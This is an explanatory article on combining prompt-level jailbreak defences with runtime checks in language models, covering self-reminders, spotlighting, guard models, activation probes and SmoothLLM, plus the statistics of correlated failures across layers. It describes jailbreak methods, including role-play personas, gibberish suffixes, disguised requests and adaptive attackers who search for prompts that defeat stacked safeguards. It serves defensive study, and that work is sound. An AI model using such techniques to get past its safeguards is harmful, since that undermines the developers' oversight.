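# Combining prompt-level jailbreak defences with runtime checks: how the layers interact

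## What are static defences and runtime checks against jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a prompt intended to get a language model to produce content that its developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Companies defend products built on language models in two main ways. A static defence, usually safety text around the user's message, is fixed before any request arrives and applies in the same way to every request. A runtime check is a test that the system runs while handling a request. It examines the prompt, the model's internal state or the response, and it can block or replace the answer. Developers often apply several defences to the same request in a set order. Each defence is then a layer, and together they form a stack.

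Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, and every other defence is added on top of this safety training. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences into six stages: safety training, guards that block harmful prompts, modifications of the prompt, interventions inside the model as it generates text, revision of the output, and guards that block harmful output.

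### How a prompt can override instructions

A developer who builds a product on a language model writes a system prompt, which sets out the model's role and limits and comes before the user's message. Software joins the prompt and the message into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model writes its reply one token at a time, predicting each from everything before it. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) point out in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* that no separate channel carries the instructions. Text that reads as an instruction can therefore steer the output wherever it appears, including in the user's message.

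Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and that developers may never fully eliminate attacks that exploit this.

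Training reduces the problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for example, describes a chain of command that gives every instruction an authority level, so that hard safety limits outrank a user's request for help making a bomb. But the model has only learned to respect this ranking, and nothing in the token sequence enforces it. Jailbreak writers exploit this, often with role-play. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023), Xie, Yi and colleagues examined 58 prompts that worked against ChatGPT and found that 57 introduced a fictional persona exempt from the usual rules.

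### Static defences

The self-reminder, from the same study, adds short texts before and after each user query that tell the model to answer responsibly and avoid harmful content. Xie and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people use reminders to keep an intention in mind. The method helped much less on Vicuna, a model with little safety training. The researchers think this is because a reminder can only reinforce what the model has already learned, so the defence depends on the safety training beneath it.

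Spotlighting marks text as data that the model should process without obeying. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft designed it for indirect prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, as described in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In that attack, an outsider hides instructions in a document that an innocent user asks the model to read. Text can be marked by delimiting, which puts a symbol before and after it, by datamarking, which puts a symbol between all the words, or by encoding, which converts the whole text into a code such as base64 that strong models can decode. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model to take no instructions from the marked text. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, partly because an attacker who learns the symbols can insert them too.

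Spotlighting fits jailbreaks less well. A document summariser can ignore every instruction in the document and still do its job, but a chatbot has to answer the user's message if it is harmless. In a jailbreak the attacker writes that entire message, so the defender can only mark all of it as data. It is also not certain why the marks work. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a version tested on Google's Gemini models, with a marker every eight characters, worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases. Delimiters at either end leave the tokens between them intact, so they protect only if the model follows the instruction to treat the marked text as data.

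In-context defence relies on examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, place one or two harmful requests ahead of the user's message, each with a refusal as its answer. Language models tend to continue a pattern, and the examples need not concern the same subject as the new request. To explain the effect, the researchers describe the model's output as a mixture of a harmful and a safe distribution:

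P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

Here λ is the weight of the harmful part, and each refusal shifts weight towards the safe part. To bring the expected harm of a response within ε of the safe part's level, it is enough to supply

k ≥ (1/Δ) · [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)]

examples, where Δ measures how sharply the two parts differ. In a model with good safety training λ is close to 0 and the middle term almost vanishes, so a few examples go a long way. The proof assumes that earlier text can move weight between the two parts but cannot change the parts themselves, which is a strong assumption when an attacker writes some of that text. The same theorem also works in the attacker's favour, since a user can supply examples of compliance.

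These methods are all forms of input hardening. They rewrite or wrap the user's message, or add instructions, to make the model less likely to follow a harmful request. None of them inspects the request, so the added text is the same for a question about cooking and a question about explosives. The model must keep following that text while it processes the attacker's words.

### Runtime checks

Runtime checks differ most in what they read, and therefore in what an attacker can hide from them.

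| Check | What it reads | What it does not read |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | How probable each token of the prompt is | The meaning of the prompt; the response |
| Guard model on input | The prompt | The response |
| Guard model on output | The response, sometimes with the prompt | The model's internal state |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numbers as it processes text | The text itself |
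| Re-reading in a fresh context | The response | The prompt and the conversation |
| Voting over perturbed copies | Responses to altered copies of the prompt | The response to the original prompt |

Researchers devised the likelihood filter against automated attacks that append near-gibberish to a request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, use a language model to calculate the probability of each token given the ones before it. A prompt passes if its average surprise stays below a threshold T:

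−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) < T

This average is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity, so the method is also called a perplexity filter. A windowed version tests short stretches of text separately, which exposes a burst of gibberish in a long, otherwise fluent message. Jain and colleagues set T so that every plainly worded harmful request in their test set passed. The filter detects strange text but cannot detect harm in ordinary language. It also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts, and the researchers suggest passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

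A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify prompts or responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the Qwen Team's guard models, which label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The operator decides whether controversial text counts as unsafe. One variant evaluates a response token by token, because a guard that checks only the complete response cannot stop text that the user has already seen.

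An output guard that checks only the response can miss harm that is apparent only from the prompt. For example, a user might ask the model to refer to dangerous chemicals by the names of foods. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, addresses this with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with the prompt while the model is still responding.

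Activation probes work from inside the protected model. As the model processes a token, its network produces long lists of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

In this formula, aₜ stands for the activations at token t, w and b are the learned values, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of neighbouring tokens in training so that a single odd token does not cause a whole exchange to be flagged. Probing began as a way to find out what information a network's internal state holds, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). As a safety check, it needs little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, whereas a guard model has to process the text again.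 *PGuard* (2026) applies the same principle to responses shown to the user as they are generated. Even with access to the internal state, probes do not always distinguish harmful intent from harmful-sounding language. In tests reported in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) describes a check in which a second instance of a language model judges whether a finished response is harmful. The second instance can be the same model that wrote the response, but it does not see the jailbreak prompt, so the prompt's persuasion has no direct effect on the verdict. The check is only as good as the model's ability to recognise harm, and an attacker can still try to obtain the answer in a form that looks innocent.

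Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that automatically generated attack strings often stop working when a few characters change. Their defence, *SmoothLLM*, makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a small share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge marks each response as harmful or not, and the system takes a majority vote and returns a random response from the winning side.

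How much the vote helps depends on how fragile the attack is. Suppose each altered copy has an 80% chance of defusing the attack. With five copies, at least three will do so about 94% of the time. If the chance per copy is only 40%, the vote succeeds about 32% of the time, which is worse than the 40% chance with a single altered copy. When most copies produce harmful responses, SmoothLLM returns one of those responses.

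### Two requests in one stack

Bayoumi and colleagues combined prompt-level defences with a runtime check. Their system puts delimiters around the user's message, tells the model to treat the contents as data, and adds a safety reminder after the message. Once the model has written a response, the same model re-reads it in a fresh context, and the system either releases the response or substitutes a refusal.

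Suppose a student asks how to kill a frozen process on a Linux computer. The hardening wraps the question in its reminder, as it does with every question. The model will probably explain the command, the check will pass the explanation as ordinary technical advice, and the student will get the answer. But the reminder may make the model cautious enough to refuse because of the word "kill", or the check may reject a good answer. The student sees a refusal either way and cannot tell which layer caused it.

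A user might ask for an email that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords, and say it is for a novel. The hardening and safety training may be enough to make the model refuse. If the model writes the email, the runtime check examines it without the story and may well flag it as a scam. The attack succeeds only if the model complies and the check passes the email.

### Where the two kinds overlap

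A guard model is static in the sense that its weights stay fixed between updates, but it counts as a runtime check because it classifies each request. Datamarking counts as a static defence because it alters every message by the same rule, without classifying it. Other methods are harder to categorise. Jain and colleagues also tested paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites every prompt without classifying it. Bayoumi and colleagues first tried a design in which a classifier selected which prompts to harden, so a runtime check switched a static defence on and off.

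### How researchers measure protection

Attack success rate is the share of target behaviours for which an attacker obtains the harmful content. A target behaviour is one harmful request in a test set, which the attacker may phrase in many ways. Luo and Han show that researchers have calculated the rate differently. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 behaviours and succeeds once on 30 of them. The average over all attempts is 3%, but the attacker has obtained the harmful content for 30% of the behaviours. The rate also depends on the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether a response is harmful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) sent identical material to the same judge twice, and its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of cases.

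A false refusal is a harmless request that gets no proper answer, whichever layer is responsible. An attack success rate means little without a false refusal rate, because a system that refuses every request blocks all attacks but is useless. The false refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used. Bayoumi and colleagues use XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, and note that ordinary traffic would produce far fewer refusals. Cunningham and colleagues measured false refusals on real traffic, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

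A fixed attack uses prompts written in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompts to get past the defence. Adaptive attackers vary greatly in strength. Bayoumi and colleagues used a language model that had ten attempts per behaviour and no information about which defence was in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their attacker full knowledge of the defence. Cunningham and colleagues used human testers, who spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system.

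### The case for layers

Developers rarely explain why they stack defences, but Alotaibi and Ahmed write that "if one detector misses, another may catch." Tests of single defences support this idea. Luo and Han compared 15 of them against a range of attacks and found that none was best everywhere, and Cunningham and colleagues start from the premise that no defence is perfectly robust. Because the layers check different things, an attack that gets past one may fail against another. For example, a likelihood filter can flag gibberish that jailbreaks the model. A fluent role-play prompt passes that filter, but an output guard can still check the harmful answer it produces. Layering is also practical because a company can add most layers to a model it cannot retrain.

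*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the programmer Simon Willison has objected to this kind of "security by complexity". On this view, the underlying weakness remains, and a sufficiently resourceful attacker should in principle find a way through. Defenders can accept much of this objection and still want the layers. Bayoumi and colleagues, for instance, aim to make attacks more difficult and do not expect to prevent them outright. The harder question is how much difficulty each layer adds. A second layer helps only with attacks that the first lets through, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found that earlier work had mostly inferred this benefit from how different the mechanisms look, without measuring it.

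## When does a second layer multiply the protection of the first?

Suppose that in a test, a hardened prompt misses 20% of attacks and an output guard misses 10%. A layer misses an attack if the attacker would get the harmful content with only that layer in place. A developer who combines the two layers might call the combined protection "additive" and mean any of three things.

In the weakest sense, a second layer multiplies the protection of the first if the guard catches some of the attacks that get past the hardened prompt. This condition is easy to meet, and it doesn't specify how many attacks the guard catches.

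"Additive" can also mean that the reductions sum in percentage points. That is impossible here, because the hardened prompt cuts the attacker's success by 80 points and the guard cuts it by 90, and the total can't exceed 100. The reductions from weaker layers could sum, but only if the layers never stop the same attack. In that case, a layer that stops 30% of attacks and another that stops 20% would together stop 50%. If the layers were independent, they would overlap on some attacks and together stop 44%.

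The last meaning is that the miss rates multiply. The guard then misses 10% of the 20% of attacks that get past the hardened prompt, which leaves 2%. This holds if the two layers fail independently, so that the guard does as well against the attacks that get past the prompt as it does against attacks in general. But those attacks are a selected group, and they may be the hardest to stop by any method.

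### The joint miss rate

For two layers that receive the same input, the share of inputs that both miss is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and φ is the failure correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is 0 when the layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed base their analysis of jailbreak stacks on this identity, which follows from the definition of correlation. If each layer is scored 1 for every input it misses and 0 for every input it catches, the covariance of the two lists of scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. φ is that covariance divided by the product of the lists' standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives the formula, with no assumption about how either layer works.

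With miss rates of 0.2 and 0.1 the square root is 0.12, so the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12φ.

| φ | Attacks out of 1,000 that both layers miss | Share of the hardened prompt's misses that the guard also misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 68 | 34% |
| 0.67 | 100 | 50% |

The table stops at 0.67 because the two layers cannot jointly miss more attacks than the guard misses alone. In general, if p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the highest possible correlation is

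φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

and it equals 1 only when the two miss rates are the same. A φ of 0.4 is therefore 60% of the maximum for this pair, but only 40% of the maximum for two equally strong layers. For this reason Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing φ between pairs with different miss rates unless the figures are normalised.

Correlation shrinks the benefit of a second layer without removing it. At φ = 0.4 the guard still catches 132 of the 200 attacks that get past the hardened prompt, compared with 180 if the layers were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed write the gain as

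p₁ × (1 − P(second layer misses | first layer misses))

which is positive whenever the second layer catches anything that the first lets through. In this case the developer keeps almost three quarters of the expected gain. From the attacker's side the same correlation looks worse, since 68 attacks succeed instead of 20.

How much protection a layer adds depends on which layers are already in place. At the maximum correlation, every attack that the guard misses also gets past the hardened prompt. Adding the guard to the hardened prompt still halves successful attacks, from 200 to 100. But a developer who already had the guard would block no more attacks by adding the hardened prompt.

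A small correlation matters most when the layers are strong. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the example of a system with two programs that each fail once in a thousand uses. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail once in a million uses. With a φ of only 0.1, the identity gives about one joint failure in ten thousand uses, roughly a hundred times as many. Littlewood and Strigini note that in some software experiments the covariance term was much larger than the product of the failure rates.

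### Why separate layers miss the same attacks

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and a vote decides the output. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

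Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then ran on a million randomly generated inputs. Six never failed, and every other program was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255.

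Some of the student programmers had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer works with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been most difficult, and the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

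*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that three-program systems assembled from the 27 programs were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that such correlation can arise without any contact between the teams. They define the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Suppose that two programs fail independently on each particular input. The chance that both fail on an input drawn at random is then

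E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var the variance. The first term is the product that independence predicts. The second is the excess, and it disappears only if every input is equally difficult.

The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, because some harmful content is easier to extract from a model than other content. Suppose that each of two layers misses 50% of easy attacks and 10% of hard ones, and that a test contains equal numbers of both. Each layer misses 30% overall, so if their misses were independent across the whole test, the joint miss rate would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But if their misses are independent only within each group, both layers miss 25% of the easy attacks and 1% of the hard ones, which averages 0.13. The difference of 0.04 is the variance in each layer's miss rate between easy and hard attacks.

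In this example, the two layers fail independently within each group. The correlation between their failures, about 0.19, comes from mixing the groups. When the first layer misses an attack, the probability that the attack was an easy one rises from 50% to 83%, so the probability that the second layer will also miss it rises from 30% to 43%.

Further layers of the same kind help less than their miss rates suggest. A third layer would cut the joint miss rate to 6.3% and a fourth to 3.1%. If the layers failed independently, the rates would be 2.7% and 0.8%. By then almost all the surviving attacks are easy ones, and each new layer stops only half of those.

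The protected model's own refusals are a source of shared difficulty, because a test of a single defence normally counts an attack as stopped even if the model would have refused without the defence. For example, a model with no added protection might give harmful answers to 50% of attacks. A hardened prompt reduces this to 20%. An output guard on the unhardened model catches four fifths of the harmful answers, which reduces it to 10%. If the guard also catches four fifths of the hardened model's harmful answers, 4% of attacks succeed against both defences together. Multiplying 20% by 10% gives only 2%, because it counts the model's own refusals twice. To predict the combined result, a developer needs the guard's miss rate on harmful answers (20% here), not the attack success rate of the model and guard together (10%).

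The layers' failures can also be negatively correlated. Littlewood and colleagues describe a later model, by Littlewood and Miller, in which two programs come from different development methods and so tend to fail on different inputs. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. For instance, one layer might miss half of role-play attacks and a tenth of encoded ones, while another has the reverse rates. Each misses 30% of an even mixture, but together they miss only 5% of each type, compared with the 9% that independence predicts.

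Littlewood and Strigini call the deliberate pursuit of this effect "tailored diversity". They argue that each layer of a defence should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. However, Littlewood and colleagues could see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application.

Measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack helps, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend for systems that detect network intrusions. Within one type, two layers together cannot miss more attacks than the better one misses alone. Averaging these limits, weighted by how common each type is, gives a ceiling on the joint miss rate without assuming the layers are independent. The ceiling is 10% for the layers with opposite weaknesses. For the layers that are both weak against easy attacks, it is 30%, which is no better than one layer, although average miss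 rates would not distinguish the two pairs.

### How many independent layers is a stack worth?

φ describes a pair, and its meaning depends on the miss rates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, proposes a figure that is easier to interpret and works for any number of layers. The setting is different: Yang studied checks that allow or block the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database, and did not include an attacker who adapts. The calculation carries over to jailbreaks because it uses only miss rates.

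Yang defines the number of multiplication-equivalent layers as

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would let through as many attacks as the real stack does. Two independent layers score exactly 2.

For the hardened prompt and the output guard, g = √(0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.141. With φ = 0.4 the joint miss rate is 0.068, so

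n = ln 0.068 / ln 0.141 ≈ 1.4

The developer runs two layers and gets the protection of about 1.4 independent ones.

The lowest possible score is usually above 1. If the hardened prompt misses every attack that the guard misses, the joint miss rate is 0.1 and the score is ln 0.1 / ln 0.141, or about 1.2. Yang calls this lowest score the floor. It equals 1 only if all the layers have the same miss rate, and it rises as their miss rates move apart. The score of 1.4 is therefore about a quarter of the way from complete overlap to independence.

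In the example with easy and hard attacks, two layers score 1.7 and four score 2.9, with a floor of 1 in both cases. In the role-play and encoding example, the stack scores 2.5 because the correlation is negative and the stack does better than two independent layers would.

A stack can score high and still be weak. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks score 2 but let through 25%, while a single layer that misses 5% scores only 1. Yang warns against reading the score as a measure of competence and reports it alongside the miss rates and the floor.

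### What researchers can measure

All these calculations need a joint miss rate, but an experiment can produce more than one figure that could be mistaken for it. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements.

| Measurement | What the attacker does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Attacks each layer separately, with prompts designed for that layer | Whether the same harmful behaviours can be reached past each layer |
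| Prompt-level co-failure | Sends the same prompts to both layers | Whether the layers miss the same prompts |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attacks the complete stack | How much harmful content the attacker obtains from the deployed system |

The identity for P(both miss) requires the prompt-level measurement, but researchers often have only the behaviour-level one, because an adaptive attacker writes new prompts for each defence. The two are easy to confuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their paper described defences as failing "on the same inputs" when the inputs were different by design.

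Two layers can be vulnerable on all the same behaviours even if no single prompt defeats both. Suppose a likelihood filter is paired with a guard model. An attacker might get harmful content past the filter with a fluent, openly harmful request, and get the same content past the guard with a string of gibberish. The behaviour then counts as reachable past each layer, but the guard would catch the fluent request and the filter would catch the gibberish.

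Repeated attempts widen the gap. In the earlier example, the hardened prompt has a miss rate of 20% and the guard 10%. Suppose they fail independently on each prompt and the attacker makes ten attempts per behaviour. For simplicity, each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier ones. The attacker then obtains 89% of the behaviours against the hardened prompt alone and 65% against the guard alone. Multiplying these figures gives 58%, but the attacker obtains only 18% against both layers, because a single prompt must defeat both and each attempt has a 2% chance of doing so. Multiplying the layers' rates is therefore correct for individual prompts but badly wrong for behaviours. With a prompt-level φ of 0.4, the attacker would obtain 51% of the behaviours against both layers.

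Two layers' failures can be almost uncorrelated across behaviours but highly correlated across prompts. A strong attacker might get 90 of 100 behaviours past each layer, with the 10 exceptions differing between layers because of luck in the search. The correlation across behaviours would then be close to zero. If the same two layers were given a shared set of weaker prompts, they could still miss exactly the same ones.

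Neither measurement shows how well the complete stack withstands an attack aimed at it. Two layers might never miss the same prompt in a shared test set because nobody wrote those prompts to defeat both at once. An attacker who targets the pair may find prompts that do. It is also possible that no such prompts exist, even for behaviours an attacker can elicit past each layer separately, because the requirements for evading one layer conflict with those for evading the other.

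The identity also assumes that both layers examine the same input side by side, but they run in sequence. A hardened prompt changes the model's responses, so the output guard receives different text from what the developer tested it on. The harmful responses that reach it might be fewer but more evasive. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, estimates based on attacking each layer separately were too optimistic wherever the data could show a difference.

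### False refusals add up

An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, but a single layer is enough to refuse a harmless request. As Yang points out, misses and false alarms therefore combine in opposite ways. For two layers with false refusal rates f₁ and f₂,

P(at least one refuses) = f₁ + f₂ − P(both refuse)

If one layer refuses 2% of harmless requests and the other refuses 3%, together they refuse between 3% and 5%. The total is 3% if the stricter layer refuses everything that the other does, and 5% if they never refuse the same request. If the layers refuse requests independently, the total is 4.94%. On a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, adding the 3% layer to the 2% layer causes between 10,000 and 30,000 more refusals a day.

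When two layers respond to the same features of a request, they tend to refuse the same harmless questions, so the second layer adds few unnecessary refusals. They also tend to miss the same attacks, so the second adds little protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that a layer unlike the others inconveniences users more, because it refuses requests that the others would have let through.

False refusals can also keep increasing after extra layers stop adding much protection. In the example with easy and hard attacks, the second layer lowered the joint miss rate by 17 percentage points and the fourth by about 3, but the fourth can add as many false refusals as the second. Seven independent layers that each refuse 2% of harmless requests would together refuse about 13%.

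A developer can change this balance by blocking a request only when both layers flag it. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same choice for systems that vote, where the designer decides how large a majority to require. If the layers' errors were independent, two layers that wrongly flag 2% and 3% of harmless requests would together block only 0.06% of them. But an attack would need to get past only one layer, so with the miss rates from the opening example, 28% of attacks would succeed instead of 2%.

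The upper limit of the 3% to 5% range can be too high or too low. If the model refuses 1% of harmless requests without any added defence, and both figures include those refusals, the total cannot exceed 4% because the layers overlap by at least 1%. The range also assumes that each layer judges the request separately, but a hardened prompt changes how the model behaves, and combining it with other layers can produce new refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 23 out of 100 harmless prompts that none of its layers had refused alone.

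### When the attacker chooses the inputs

Some security specialists object to using probability for attacks because an attacker acts deliberately, not at random. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender still does not know which attack will come next, or when. People once made a similar objection about software, because a program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time. Its failures are still uncertain because no one knows when that input will arrive.

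Reliability engineers also deal with unknown correlation by testing the complete system. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of no more than one in a thousand requires about 4,600 tests without a failure. By the same calculation, a stack that blocked every attack in a random sample of 100 could still have a true miss rate of up to 4.5%. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that aircraft require.

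These methods depend on the test inputs resembling the ones the system will receive in use. The inputs to an aircraft's control software depend on the weather, the pilots and the aircraft, and nobody chooses them to make two programs fail, whereas a jailbreak attacker searches for inputs that defeat both layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the analogy with reliability engineering fails here, because the theory assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, even if that distribution is unknown.

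In the example with easy and hard attacks, the joint miss rate was 13% when the two kinds were equally common. Suppose the attacker learns which requests are easy and sends only those. Each layer then misses half of them, and the layers fail independently within the easy group, so the joint miss rate rises to 25%. Because φ falls to 0, the stack scores a full two multiplication-equivalent layers even though it protects less well than before.

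The layers with opposite weaknesses protect better, since they jointly miss 5% of attacks whether the attacker uses role-play or encoding. But that figure is an average over many prompts, and an attacker who finds one prompt that defeats both layers can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness. Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat the first successful intrusion separately from later ones, and suggest the average time until that first intrusion as a measure of security.

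Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a correlation means little without a description of the attacker who produced it. They advise treating an estimate from a weak attacker as an upper limit on how different the layers are.

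## How much does checking the response add to a hardened prompt?

Bayoumi and colleagues added a response check to a hardened prompt on two small models. Against fixed attacks, the check stopped 47% of the harmful answers that got past the hardening on Qwen2.5-7B and 33% on Llama-3.1-8B. Against an attacker with ten attempts at each behaviour, the full set of defences still failed on 45% of behaviours on Qwen and 12% on Llama.

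### How the experiment worked

Both models have open weights and are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The researchers took 300 target behaviours from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They had also tried the AdvBench and JailbreakBench test sets, but the undefended models refused almost all of those prompts, which left almost nothing for a defence to improve.

The stack is the one described earlier. It applies spotlighting with delimiters, then a safety reminder, then a check in which the same model re-reads its response in a fresh context and gives a one-word verdict.

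Bayoumi and colleagues used a separate classifier, published with HarmBench, to decide whether each attack had succeeded, and they kept it out of the defence. If the response check had applied the classifier's criterion, it would have blocked exactly the answers that the classifier counts as successes, and the combined defence would have looked better than it was.

In the fixed test, each model received each HarmBench prompt once. In the adaptive test, another small model, Mistral-7B, acted as the attacker. It wrote a prompt from a description of the behaviour, received the reply that the defence released and the classifier's verdict on whether the attempt had succeeded, and tried again up to ten times. The researchers had to instruct the attacker not to soften its goal. Without that instruction it would, for example, turn a request to argue for a position into a request to rebut it, and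 the defended model would give a harmless answer.

The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Spotlighting and reminder | 18.3% | not tested | 6.0% | not tested |
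| Spotlighting, reminder and response check | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

### What each part stopped

The researchers ran the hardening only with the check in place, but they saved and graded every response the check blocked to see what the hardened model would have released without it. The last two rows of the table therefore describe the same responses with and without the check, so chance variation between runs cannot explain the difference. On Qwen, 55 of the 300 responses were harmful, and the check blocked 26 of them. On Llama, it blocked 6 of 18 harmful responses.

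The reminder, the second prompt measure, stopped a much smaller share of attacks when added to spotlighting than on its own. On Qwen, it stopped 31% of the attacks that succeeded against the undefended model, but only about 10% of those that still succeeded with spotlighting. On Llama, the shares were 63% and about 14%. These shares are rough because they compare separate runs and rest on few attacks, but the drop is large on both models.

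Other prompt-level methods did worse than either measure. Four of them use prompt-injection techniques as defences, for example by adding a fake response that declares the task complete and then repeating the request. With these four, the attack success rate on Qwen was between 24.0% and 38.0%, compared with 34.0% with no defence.

### Why a check outside the conversation adds more

Spotlighting and the self-reminder both depend on the model obeying an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text. A prompt that gets the model to ignore one instruction may well get it to ignore the other. Bayoumi and colleagues point out that in the adaptive test on Qwen, the attacker also obtained 73% of the behaviours it had obtained despite spotlighting when the model was defended by the self-reminder. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker obtained 60% of all behaviours despite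 the self-reminder, so an overlap of about 60% would be expected by chance. The 73% also compares behaviours rather than individual prompts, because the attacker wrote new prompts for each defence.

The response check does not depend on the hardened prompt's instructions, and the model reviews its answer without seeing the attacker's message. The model's task also changes from fulfilling a request to judging a text.

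Asking a model to check for harm seems to make a difference in itself. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested models on harmless tasks where the user supplied harmful text. When the prompt asked for a safety check first, the rate of harmful responses fell below 5% on several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. The models' actions matched their own safety judgements more than 93% of the time. They could recognise the harm but often did not act on it unless the prompt asked them to look for it.

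Even so, the check let through more than half of the hardened model's harmful answers on both Qwen and Llama.

### An attacker with ten attempts

Repeated attempts raised attack success for every defence. With the full stack, it rose from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama. The check was active throughout, so the attacker saw only what the stack released and had to find prompts that got past all the layers.

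The stack held up much better on Llama than on Qwen. Against fixed prompts, it prevented 82% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Llama and 71% on Qwen. With ten attempts, it prevented 75% on Llama and 39% on Qwen. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute the difference to the check, which depends on the judgement of the model that performs it. That is plausible but unproven, because the self-reminder alone also held up far better on Llama.

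How much the check contributed in the adaptive test is also uncertain, because the researchers did not run the attack against the two input measures together without the check. The full stack can only be compared with each input measure alone. On Qwen, the full stack beat the reminder by 15.3 percentage points and spotlighting by 11.7, and both differences are statistically significant. On Llama, it beat the reminder by 4.7 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.10). This experiment therefore gives developers using Llama no firm evidence that adding the other two measures improves on the reminder alone.

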